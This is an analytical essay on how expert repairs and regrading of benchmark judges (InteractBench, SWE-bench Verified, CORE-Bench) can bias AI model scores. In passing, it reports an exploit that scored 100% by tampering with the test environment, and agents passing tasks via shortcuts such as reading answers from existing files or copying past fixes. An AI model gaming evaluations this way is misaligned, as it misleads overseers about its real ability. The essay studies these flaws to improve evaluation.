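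The remaining errors are mostly false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the unrepaired judges that Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are known to be correct.

Veritas also depends on earlier expert work. About 18,800 of its rules come from PRBench, a collection of rubrics written by professionals. People also settled by hand the cases where an official verdict contradicted a trial answer's intended label. More information didn't help by itself. Without the nine principles, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the agent wrote extra checks that rejected correct work. The coding agent on which Veritas is built scored 0.56. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. Most of the answers they judged were constructed, for example by cutting a reference solution short, and real attempts may be harder to judge.

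### Comparing the figures

The table sets out the projects that report expert work in some detail.

| Project | What experts did | Share touched | Experts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AetherCode* | Added tests and audited every test suite | All 456 problems audited | 67 programmers and a review team | — |
| E2EDev, from Liu and colleagues | Revised requirements, test cases and scripts | About 20% of requirements, nearly 50% of test cases, 20% of scripts | 5 testing experts | 3.5 hours per project |
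| Universal Verifier, from Rosset and colleagues | Designed one judge for all tasks | All tasks | 1 researcher | 3 weeks |
| SWE-bench Verified, as reported by Zhang and colleagues | Screened existing tasks and tests | All 1,699 tasks screened, 68.3% discarded | 93 developers | — |

The shares can't be ranked because "touched" means something different in each row. An AetherCode reviewer may have read a test suite and changed nothing, while InteractBench experts revised the judging code for each of their 31 problems. E2EDev counts requirements, test cases and scripts separately. Each project has about 15 test cases and nearly half of all test cases were revised, so almost every project must contain at least one revision, and E2EDev's share of touched tasks would be close to 100%.

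The numbers of people are no easier to compare. If nobody's work overlapped, each SWE-bench developer would have screened about 18 tasks, and each of AetherCode's 67 programmers would have handled about 7 problems. But the SWE-bench developers judged existing tests, while AetherCode's programmers had to find inputs that would break particular programs. As for time, the three weeks spent on the Universal Verifier produced a judge that can be reused on new tasks, so the time per task falls with use, whereas E2EDev requires another 3.5 hours for every new project.

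### Leaving tasks out

A benchmark can also avoid expert work by excluding tasks that are hard to judge. Yang and colleagues excluded every Codeforces problem that needed a special checker. They kept a remaining problem only if ten correct solutions to it produced identical outputs, and then only if it had enough wrong submissions. This left 500 problems. A program can judge them by comparing outputs.

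Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept several answers. If so, the first step alone removes that quarter. This can bias scores because it selectively removes problems such as those that ask for any valid route, schedule or arrangement, and a model may be better or worse at these than at the rest. For example, a model that solves 60% of the problems with a single answer and 40% of the others would score 55% on the full set and 60% after the exclusion, even if every verdict is right. This benchmark measures how well models write tests, so the exclusion also removes the problems on which Klear-CodeTest and CodeContests+ had the most trouble with their checkers.

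Other projects exclude tasks for similar reasons. E2EDev kept 46 of 158 shortlisted applications, leaving out those that needed a database or would take much more than five minutes to test. SWE-bench Verified excluded far more tasks than it kept. Dropping the 31 problems from InteractBench would have made all the expert repairs unnecessary, but it would also have removed a tenth of the benchmark, including problem 1847E.

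### Whether one round is enough

SWE-bench Verified has the longest record of what happens after an expert review. In the 2024 review, developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for having tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded more tasks than that, so they must have removed at least 7% for other reasons. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI released 500 of them as the benchmark.

A later project, UTBoost, found 26 tasks among them with the opposite problem, false acceptances. These are harder to spot by reading the tests, because a reviewer has to think of a wrong repair that would pass. The review had not removed all the false rejections either. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

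Another fault was in the program that ran the tests, so even a perfect review of each task's tests would have missed it. The program ran the tests in an environment that the agent or its repair could modify, and accepted their output as genuine. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that used this fault to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving a single task. It also scored 100% on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks.

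Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and τ-bench have all had outside audits and repairs since their release, and CORE-Bench's maintainers also found grading errors late. One round of expert work has therefore often not been enough for such benchmarks. It is more likely to be enough for contest problems with precise statements, such as problem 1847E, where a proof backs the repaired check. But a bug report rarely defines every acceptable fix, so a new model can always submit one that the reviewers had not considered.

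## The argument that a one-time repair cannot bias results, premise by premise

SWE-bench Verified still had faults after its expert review, but an incomplete repair is not necessarily a biased one. A builder can admit that some faults remain and still maintain that the repair favoured no model over another. The case for this is strong, and InteractBench fits it well:

1. The experts finish the repair before anyone uses the judge to score a model.
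2. They change only the judge, so the model gets the same task as before and no help with it.
3. Every model then faces the same judge.
4. The repair brings verdicts closer to what the task statement requires.

It seems to follow that the repair cannot bias the reported scores.

"Bias" needs a definition here, because a repair is supposed to change scores. Suppose someone runs the same answers from one model through the old judge and then the new one. Let C⁺ be the number of correct answers that go from fail to pass, and C⁻ the number that go from pass to fail. Let W⁺ and W⁻ be the same counts for wrong answers. The number of passes then changes by

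**(C⁺ − W⁻) + (W⁺ − C⁻)**

The first bracket is *correction*, because those verdicts used to be wrong and are now right. The second is a form of *leakage*, which is any change an intervention makes to a model's score for reasons other than the correctness of the answers the model would have given anyway. A repair can also cause leakage without producing any wrong verdicts, if it gives the model information that changes its answers. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that repairs correct verdicts without causing any leakage.

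### Finishing before the scoring starts

An expert can finish a repair before scoring and still have seen answers from the models that will be scored. Builders often try out a benchmark on a few models first, and the questions those models fail are an obvious place to look for faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks this way. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One school maths problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key says 2. A model's answer of 14 does not match the key, so a person looks at the question and corrects the key.

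This saves a lot of reading, but the faults it finds depend on the pilot models. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss an ambiguous question if every model's answer happened to follow the same interpretation as the key. Suppose 10 of 100 keys are wrong and there is only one pilot model. It answers 6 of those 10 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other 4. The experts see the 6 disagreements and fix those keys. The pilot model now gets full marks on all 10 questions, including the 4 it answered wrongly, while a later model that answers all 10 correctly gets only 6. The better model is 4 points behind on these questions even though the experts finished before scoring and changed only keys that were wrong.

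A defender can reply that more pilot models would shrink this effect, since a wrong key survives only if all of them agree with it. Builders can also leave the pilot models out of the results or skip pilot runs. This last reply works for InteractBench, because Li and colleagues used human submissions and mutants to find the faults in their draft judges. Their later audit did use model-written programs, and they submitted a sample of five per problem to the official sites by hand, where the rules allowed it, to compare the verdicts. Any repair prompted by this audit would have been post-hoc, but they report none.

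The premise therefore has to cover what the experts saw as well as when they finished. It also requires a *freeze*, a point after which nobody may change the judge for a given set of reported results. Without a freeze, "before scoring" has no fixed meaning, because a builder can always score the models again.

### Help during a run

In most benchmarks the model submits its answer before the judge runs, so a change to the judge cannot affect the answer. Such a change can affect later answers when the model gets several attempts and receives the result of each. In a test separate from their main scores, Li and colleagues gave the model feedback from the run after each failed attempt and let it revise its program, for up to five rounds. GPT-5.2 solved 53.1% of the problems in the first round and 67.7% by the end of the fifth.

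In this setting, a repair changes the feedback the model reads. If the tests for problem 1847E included an ambiguous array, the unrepaired judge would have rejected a correct program, and the model would have searched for a nonexistent mistake. The repaired judge accepts the program, which is still the feedback the task is meant to give. But an expert might also write a more helpful error message, such as one explaining that another array would produce the same replies, which would give the model part of the solution.

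The defender can point out that the main InteractBench scores come from programs written without any feedback. When models did receive feedback, it helped less than independent attempts in all five configurations compared. GPT-5.2, for example, reached 70.5% with five independent attempts. However, this comparison used the same judges throughout, so it doesn't measure the effect of a repair that changes the feedback.

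Interactive problems have a second channel, because the interactor exchanges data with the program that the model wrote. If a repaired interactor reveals more than it should, the program can use the extra information even though the model never sees it. Another experiment by Li and colleagues, on 150 problems, suggests how much such information might help. When the programs received all the hidden data at the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 51.1% to 76.7%, while that of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, rose only from 5.6% to 9.3%. A faulty repair would rarely reveal that much, but even a small leak could help some models far more than others.

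### Exposure after publication

Builders publish their judges so that other people can run them, and developers may later train new models on the published files. Each InteractBench task comes with its interactor and hidden test cases. The repaired interactor for 1847E contains a working method for recognising ambiguous arrays, which a correct program must also recognise in some way. A model that learned the method from this file would answer correctly and deserve to pass, but the benchmark would no longer measure whether the model could work out the method itself. The models in the original study can't have gained from this, because they were trained before the repaired judges existed.

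Exposure has already spoiled one expert-screened benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark, which the company had released only 18 months earlier, as increasingly contaminated. This means that its tasks or solutions had appeared in models' training data. The expert review probably didn't cause the contamination, because the tasks are real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes were public before any expert looked at them. A repair adds to the exposure only if it makes new information public.

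Mistakes that remain in a published judge can make exposure worse. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used results from 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is, so a question with an unexpected pattern of results stands out. Of the 200 questions ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong or disputable key. One leading reward model (a model that grades other models' answers) agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

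A capable model should disagree with a wrong key, so Land suggests that this one either saw the benchmark in training or was tuned too closely to it. If 5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, an advantage of 40 percentage points on those questions would add 2 points to the model's total score. Correcting the keys would remove the advantage.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then reviewed the benchmark, found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed, and withdrew its recommendation. If that share applies to the public tasks, a model that passed 80.3% of them must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones.

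Some of these tasks were vague or misleading, but a model could still have passed them by guessing what was meant. Others had overly strict tests, which a model can most surely pass by reproducing the original developers' fix. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An overly strict judge is therefore particularly unfair to models that work out their own solution.

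### The same judge for every model

A shared judge can still affect models unequally, and so can its repair. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the judges for 10 of them reject every answer. One model actually solves 80% of the tasks and another solves 20%, and each has the same success rate on those 10 tasks as on the other 90. The table shows their scores with the old judges, after a correct repair, and after a careless repair that makes the 10 faulty judges accept every answer.

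| Judge for the 10 faulty tasks | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every answer | 72 | 18 | 54 |
| Gives correct verdicts | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Accepts every answer | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The correct repair gives the stronger model 8 more points and the weaker model 2, which widens the gap from 54 to 60. The entire change is correction, not favouritism, because the old judge had failed four times as many correct answers from the stronger model. In the formula above, C⁺ is 8 for the stronger model and 2 for the weaker, and the other three counts are zero.

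The careless repair raises each model's score by 10 points, so the gap stays at 54. It treats the models more equally, but 2 of the stronger model's new passes and 8 of the weaker model's are wrong answers. Whether models gain equally is therefore no evidence of whether a repair is fair or biased.

A correction can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 50 tasks, including 9 of the 10 with a faulty judge, and model B solves 48, including 2 of those 10. B leads 46 to 41 before the repair, and A leads 50 to 48 after it. This could easily happen if faulty judges were more common on difficult problems, which only some models can solve.

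Real judges also make mistakes at different rates for different models. Rosset and colleagues checked the original judges of three web benchmarks against the verdicts of their own Universal Verifier. On Online-Mind2Web, the original judge passed 23% of the failed runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, but 49% of the failed runs by GPT-5. On WebTailBench, the figures were 25% and 49%. This may be because a more capable agent fails in less obvious ways.

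Switching judges widened GPT-5's lead over the other agent from 16.0 to 33.1 points on WebVoyager but narrowed it from 22.9 to 16.7 on WebTailBench. The Universal Verifier itself rejects many successful runs, so its figures aren't the true gaps either.

A shared judge prevents anyone from applying a lenient standard to one model and a strict one to another, but it can still be wrong more often about one model than the other. In the example with 100 tasks, the wider gap was fair only because the new verdicts were right. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the repair brings verdicts closer to the task statement.

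### Whether experts get it right

Experts often disagree about whether an agent has succeeded. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by web agents, each judged by expert annotators. Rosset and colleagues had an expert of their own recheck 30 runs, chosen at random from the completed runs that the annotators had marked successful. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find which item on a page had a desktop screenshot as its picture. It chose a mattress listing that showed a phone screenshot, and the original annotators accepted that choice.

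Rosset and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of 27%. That term normally means the share of failed runs that pass, but 8 out of 30 is the share of passes that a second expert disputed. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 14% and 44%. The sample also included only runs marked as successes, so it could not include successful runs wrongly marked as failures.

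It also doesn't settle who was right, because the expert followed the team's own guidelines, which cover some debatable cases. Someone who asks for a table through one booking site may or may not mind if the agent uses another. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants a table, so the choice of site doesn't matter unless the user says it does. This is reasonable, but it helps agents that switch sites when they run into trouble. An equally sincere but stricter expert could write the opposite rule and lower those agents' scores. When the task statement doesn't settle a question, an expert can't make the verdict more faithful to the statement.

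The defender can reasonably reply that contest problems are much more precise than web tasks, and that an expert who repairs a contest judge can test it against official verdicts. The InteractBench experts also worked only on judges that had repeatedly failed validation, so even if 3 of every 10 repairs had gone wrong, the other 7 would still have been improvements. The risk of expert error is therefore a good reason to check repairs, but it rarely justifies leaving a judge broken.

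A repair can also fit the pool of answers that exposed the fault without fixing the fault itself. If the judge rejects a few correct programs, an expert could add an exception for exactly those cases. The judge would then pass validation but still reject the next correct program that takes a slightly different approach. Li and colleagues checked the 1847E repair against every short array to rule this out, but they describe no such check for the other 30 repairs. A simple precaution is to hold back some of the labelled programs until the expert has finished, because the expert can't tailor a repair to programs they haven't seen.

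Even a flawless repair can distort a comparison if the pool reveals only some of the faults. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and the judge wrongly fails 5 correct programs from each, so both score 55. The first model's 5 programs use methods that also appear among the human submissions in the pool, but the second model's 5 use methods that don't. The pool therefore reveals only the faults that affect the first model, and after the experts fix them, the scores are 60 and 55.

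Every verdict that the repair changed was wrong before and is right now. The experts finished before scoring, saw no model's answers, gave no help and produced one judge for everybody. All four premises are true, but a real tie has turned into a five-point lead. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises, at least not for comparisons between models. The new judge makes 5 mistakes instead of 10, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the old judge's mistakes happened to cancel out in the comparison, and the remaining ones don't.

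### When the judge's builders are also tested

InteractBench carries a further risk of bias, unrelated to the experts, because two of the models it tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, also drafted its judges. These two models scored highest, with Gemini solving 55.4% of the problems on a single attempt and GPT-5.2 solving 54.2%. The next best of the 16 configurations, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, solved 33.2%.

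The innocent explanation for both the models' role and their scores is that they were the strongest models in the test. Anyone who needs a model to write difficult judging code will pick the best ones available, and those models will probably also do well on the problems.

The worrying explanation is that a model may interpret an ambiguous statement the same way when writing the judge and when solving the problem. The first interactor for 1847E shows how this could happen. It wrongly treated a triangle as proof that the array was identifiable. On a hidden array of 1s with a single 2, a program based on the same assumption would guess 2, 3 or 4 for that element instead of printing "! -1". If the interactor accepted a matching array, the program would pass that test one time in three, while a correct program would always fail it.

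Official verdicts make this much less likely, since the faulty interactor would also have rejected the accepted human submissions. But a shared misreading can survive if no human submission contradicts it. For example, a problem statement might not specify whether a program may repeat a question, and the drafting model might write a judge that forbids it. If none of the 15 accepted programs repeats a question, the judge passes validation. It then rejects any tested program that does, and the drafting model's own programs are the least likely to do so.

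Misread rules of this kind probably can't explain the whole lead. Programs that break the message format or exceed the question limit make up about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's failures, or 14% of all its programs. Even if the judge wrongly rejected all of them, the model's score would rise only to 47%. However, a misreading could also affect which final answers the judge accepts, and wrong answers make up most of the remaining failures.

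### Evidence that models favour their own benchmarks

Research on benchmarks built entirely by models suggests that the worry is justified. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate a benchmark and then take all seven. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths questions than on a human-made benchmark, and 0.058 higher on its own language questions. If the reference group averages 60%, a difference of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

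Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause. A model might do well on its own benchmark because the wording suits it, because it chose topics it handles well, or because the answer key contains its own mistakes, so that it gets credit for repeating them in the test. To isolate the effect of the answer key, they kept the questions from the human-made benchmarks and had each model write only the key. The excess was still 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in language, nearly as large as when the model wrote the whole benchmark.

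This resembles InteractBench, where people wrote the problems and models wrote the judges. The main difference is that each InteractBench judge had to reproduce 30 official verdicts, while nobody checked these answer keys against any outside verdicts. The effect should therefore be smaller in InteractBench, though Li and colleagues did not measure it.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text graded its translations. Each model ranked itself first, and Claude did so by a clear margin even though the other two ranked it last. Writing the texts and grading the translations each contributed to the bias, which was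 larger when the same model did both.

The bias depends heavily on the setting. It was much weaker when the models wrote English texts to be translated into Bemba or Aymara, and close to zero for most models on general chatbot prompts in English and Korean. Contest statements are usually in English, which is some reassurance, but judging a program is a very different task from grading a translation.

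Xu and colleagues also had the three models rank three weaker open-source models. The rankings largely agreed, except that GPT-4.1 favored one of the open-source models. This suggests that InteractBench's ranking is more reliable for models that had no part in drafting than for the two that did. The order of those two is the least certain, since even a slight bias could reverse their 1.2-point gap.

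### Whether expert repair reduces the risk

The premise probably holds for the tasks that experts repaired. An expert who rereads the statement can notice an assumption that both models share, as happened in 1847E. But the experts started from the models' drafts, so some of the models' assumptions may remain in the parts they left unchanged. People who read a machine's reasoning can also accept it too easily, as some annotators in the Universal Verifier study may have done.

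The larger limitation is that experts repaired only 31 tasks. The models may have drafted judges for as many as 298 of the 322 tasks, since only the 24 olympiad problems certainly came with official judging programs. A draft reached the experts only if it kept disagreeing with the expected verdicts. A misreading that the pool couldn't expose caused no disagreement, so the judge went into the benchmark without an expert repair. The repairs therefore did least to correct the errors that would favour the drafting models.

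Outside verdicts on model-written programs are better protection. The audit by Li and colleagues provides some, but five programs per problem is a small share of the 160 the benchmark scored, and they don't report how often the verdicts agreed. Another option is to have a model that isn't being tested draft the judges. A builder who can't do that could let several models check one another. In the method Yuan and colleagues propose, each model sees the others' answers before it settles on an answer key. Combined with varying the topics and wording and giving less weight to the more biased benchmarks, this raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

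### The conclusion that survives

A model-blind repair can't be aimed at a particular model's answers, which removes the most direct way to manipulate a score. If the model also gets no extra information from the repair, during the run or in training, the repair doesn't change its answers. Any change in its score then comes from the new verdicts, and is a correction to the extent that those verdicts are right. All of this holds whether the experts repaired the judge once or ten times.

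A comparison between two models also requires that the judge's remaining mistakes not affect one model more than the other. The InteractBench repairs meet the conditions on timing and help for the scores in the original study. Li and colleagues also searched every array of up to nine numbers for problem 1847E and found no ambiguous array that the repaired check missed. For the other 30 repaired tasks, and for the judges that the two leading models drafted without expert repair, the conclusion depends on verdicts that nobody has checked as thoroughly.

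## Corrections made after a model's answers have been seen

Experts who regrade answers after seeing them know whose score will change, so regrading lacks the main safeguard of repairs made without knowing how any model answered. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, is a small and well-documented case. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software the code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. This version has 45 tasks from computer science, social science and medicine.

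### From 42% to 95.5%

In late November 2025, CORE-Bench's maintainers, a team led from Princeton University, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the same model scored 78% in another scaffold, Claude Code, and that the judge had rejected some correct answers. The maintainers spent three days checking his findings. On December 3, Kapoor (2025) announced a corrected score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

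The rise has two causes, and the exact percentages on the project's leaderboard make it possible to separate them.

| Scaffold and verdicts | Tasks passed | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic verdicts | 19 of 45 | 42.2% | — |
| Claude Code, automatic verdicts | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Code, after regrading and removal of one task | 42 of 44 | 95.5% | +17.7 |

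About two thirds of the rise came from the change of scaffold, which produced new answers for the same judge to grade and involved no expert intervention. The last 17.7 points came from regrading, which changed the verdicts on existing answers, so only these points concern the judge.

However, this split depends on the order of the steps, because the maintainers did not publish regraded results for CORE-Agent. Kapoor reports grading errors on eight tasks. If CORE-Agent had also lost a pass to these errors on all eight, its corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%. If it had lost none, its score would be 41% or 43%, depending on whether it had passed the task that the maintainers removed. With corrected verdicts, Claude Code's advantage could therefore be from 34 to 55 points.

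The scaffold's effect also varied between models. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's automatically graded score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The maintainers were unsure why, but suggested that the newer models might be better tuned to Claude Code.

Some of the grading errors came from the way the judge handled numbers. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, print the calculation. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

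**m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)**

where t is a constant from statistical tables, 4.30 for three runs. If the runs gave 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918, then s is 0.003 and the judge accepts anything from about 0.900 to 0.930. But if all three gave exactly 0.915, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent whose computer returned 0.9150000001 would fail. The judge was therefore strictest on the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce. Other errors came from questions with more than one reasonable reading, where the judge accepted only one.

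### Seven changed verdicts or eight

The published figures for the regrading don't obviously add up. According to Kapoor, people checked Opus 4.5's answers on the eight affected tasks and marked all of them correct. They also removed one other task, and the agent's failures fell from ten to two. If the removed task was one of those ten, only seven failures could have become passes. Eight new passes would have left one failure, for a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%.

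One explanation is that the agent had originally passed the removed task. Removing that task leaves 34 passes and 10 failures, and changing eight failures to passes gives exactly 42 passes and 2 failures. The maintainers removed the task as impossible because the paper's code had to download a dataset that was no longer online, but an agent can sometimes pass an impossible task by guessing or by finding the answer in a results file that came with the code. Another explanation is that one of the eight affected tasks already counted as a pass, so confirming it changed nothing.

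Nadgir and colleagues don't settle this. Although their count of seven tasks with grading errors appears to match, it comes from a later and wider review, and they don't say which of the seven the maintainers had regraded in December. The difference is only one task, or 2.3 points, but it matters more for classifying the intervention, because in one explanation the maintainers also removed a pass that the agent hadn't earned.

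### One corrected entry among 49

The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 49 entries. Only the entry for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a hand-validated score, shown in brackets after the automatic score of 77.78%. In November 2026, the home page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* still showed both scores. The team also reported there that it had paused adding new models so it could concentrate on measuring reliability.

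Keeping the automatic score visible helps because readers can still compare entries scored the same way. The next entry, Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, passed 28 of 45 tasks by the automatic verdicts (62.2%), which is 15.6 points behind Opus 4.5 on the same verdicts. Comparing Opus 4.5's headline 95.5% with that 62.2% gives a lead of 33 points, more than twice as large. If the judge had wrongly failed Sonnet 4.5 on the same eight tasks, its corrected score would be 36 of 44 (81.8%), and Opus 4.5 would lead by less than 14 points. Both entries used the same scaffold, so Sonnet 4.5 may well have lost passes to the same faults.

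### The maintainers' case for checking by hand

Kapoor argues that many grading errors appear only when agents become capable. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and one of the most common reasons they failed was that they couldn't install compatible versions of the required software. An agent that never gets the code to run can't report a correct number in an unexpected form. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method slightly different from the one the builders expected, and the judge marked it wrong. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of the benchmark and that the last 20% needed people.

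For example, suppose the judge wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 5% of wrong ones. For an agent that solves 20% of the tasks, only about 3% of the rejections are mistakes, so a person would read nearly 40 failed runs to find one. For an agent that solves 90%, almost half are mistakes. A few hours of reading can then change the score substantially, as it did here, where people overturned seven or eight of the ten original failures.

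Some of these faults were foreseeable, though. The builders could have discovered the zero-width intervals by running one deterministic paper on another computer, without waiting for a better agent. The argument about capability also applies to false acceptances, because an agent that gets further into a task has more opportunities to find an answer in an old output file. Reading the failed runs can't reveal this, since a run that uses such an answer passes.

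### The effect of reviewing only rejections

The size of this one-sided effect follows from the observed-score formula, p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, where p is the true success rate and r and a are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance. Suppose people reread every rejected answer and judge all of them correctly. They restore the share pr that the judge had wrongly failed. Nobody rereads the passes, so the wrong answers among them, (1 − p)a, stay in the score. Adding pr to the original formula gives

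**reviewed score = p + (1 − p)a**

The reviewed score is never below the true value p, and it is above p whenever the judge has passed a wrong answer. If p = 0.70, r = 0.10 and a = 0.05, the automatic score is 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645 and the reviewed score is 0.70 + 0.015 = 0.715. The automatic score is 5.5 points too low and the reviewed score is 1.5 points too high, so the review gives a clearly better estimate of how good this model is.

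The review may not bring the score closer to the truth, because the two kinds of error partly cancel beforehand. It does so only if pr is more than twice (1 − p)a, or equivalently if p exceeds 2a/(r + 2a), which is 50% with these error rates.

| True success rate | Automatic score | Reviewed score | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 14.5% | Automatic |
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | Equally close |
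| 70% | 64.5% | 71.5% | Reviewed |
| 90% | 81.5% | 90.5% | Reviewed |

The CORE-Bench review came when the agent was already passing most tasks, where such a review does the most good.

Reviewing only one model's answers distorts comparisons. If a rival also solves 70% of the tasks but nobody rereads its answers, its score stays at 0.645, and the reviewed model leads by 7 points although the two are equally good. This false lead is pr, so it grows with the model's ability (p) and the judge's strictness (r). The rival would have to solve about 78% of the tasks to match the reviewed model's score. For the same reason, comparing a corrected score of 95.5% with 48 uncorrected entries is unfair, even if every changed verdict was right.

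Reviewing both models' rejected answers removes the false lead. Each model then scores p + (1 − p)a, and if a is the same for both, the measured gap between them is (1 − a) times the true gap. In this example, the measured gap is 95% of the true gap, compared with 85% under the automatic verdicts. Reviewing only rejections can therefore improve a ranking, provided that every model's rejections are reviewed and the false acceptance rate is the same for every model.

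Reviewers also make mistakes, and when they review only rejected answers, those mistakes can only add passes. If they wrongly pass one in ten of the answers that the judge rightly failed, the reviewed score in the example rises by another 2.9 points, to about 74%. The risk is greatest for vague questions, because reviewers may be inclined to accept a sensible answer from a strong model. In December the reviewers also knew which agent they were grading, and the person who submitted the agent had pointed out the errors. There is no sign that either fact affected the verdicts, but blind grading would have ruled it out.

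### What the passes contained

The maintainers later checked the passed runs as well. For CORE-Bench v1.1, a new version of the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues had language models search the records of the best agents. In failed runs, the models looked for correct work that the judge had rejected. In passed runs, they looked for agents that had not reproduced the paper properly or had made the wrong final calculation. In all runs, they looked for answers that an agent could read from existing files. People then inspected every failure and every run that the models had flagged.

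They found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question, an over-strict judge or missing data. They also found shortcuts in 20 tasks, four of which had errors too, so 31 tasks had at least one fault. One shortcut let the agent guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Another let it get a count from a spreadsheet with a single short command, without running the paper's code.

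This finding means that *a*, which the December review did not address, was probably not negligible. It doesn't give a corrected version of the 95.5%, because a task may contain a shortcut that Opus 4.5 did not use in December. If three of the 42 passes were unearned, the score would fall to 88.6%.

The maintainers' changes to the grading script all made it accept more answers. It now allows a small tolerance at the ends of each interval and accepts unrounded values, "True" in either of two data formats, and alternative answers to some questions. The maintainers dealt with shortcuts by removing tasks or questions. In all, they removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39.

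On v1.1, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code passed 35 of 39 tasks (89.7%). This was a new run on a partly different set of tasks, so the drop from 95.5% doesn't measure how lenient the December graders were. With CORE-Agent, the same model passed 32 tasks (82.1%), three fewer than with Claude Code. In November 2025 the gap had been 16 tasks. The judge may have contributed to that gap by rejecting more of CORE-Agent's correct answers, but the tasks had since changed, and CORE-Agent now had five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes. Regrading the old CORE-Agent run would have separated these causes, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't do so.

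### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have long known about the same problem. To evaluate a new test for an infection, they compare it with an established one, which also makes mistakes. In *discrepant analysis*, or *discrepancy analysis*, they use a third test to settle the cases where the first two disagree, then recalculate the new test's accuracy. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

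To see where the bias comes from, suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an infection. A new test and an old one each find 80% of the infected people and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy ones, and their errors are independent.

| Result | Infected people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 64 | 9 |
| Only the new test positive | 16 | 81 |
| Only the old test positive | 16 | 81 |
| Both tests negative | 4 | 729 |

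The old test flags 170 people, and the new test also flags 73 of them. If the researchers treat the old test as the truth, the new one appears to find only 43% of infections. They then retest everyone on whom the tests disagree, using a third test that is always right. Of the people retested, 32 are infected, and the new test had flagged 16 of them. But the researchers don't retest anyone on whom the tests agree, so 9 healthy people whom both tests flagged still count as infected, and 4 infected people whom both tests missed still count as healthy. The new test now appears to find 89 of 105 infections, or 85%, when it actually finds 80%.

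In CORE-Bench, the agent's answer corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the old test, and the human reviewer to the third test. An answer is rejected when it disagrees with the key and passes when it agrees. Nobody rechecks a pass, even if a wrong answer matches a wrong key or the agent finds the right number without doing the work. As with the tests, the original figure is too low, and the corrected one is closer to the truth but too high.

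One proposed remedy is to also retest a sample of the cases where the tests agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues caution that further research must show whether this removes enough of the bias. A benchmark team could similarly reread a random sample of the answers marked as passing and use it to estimate how many of the rest are wrong.

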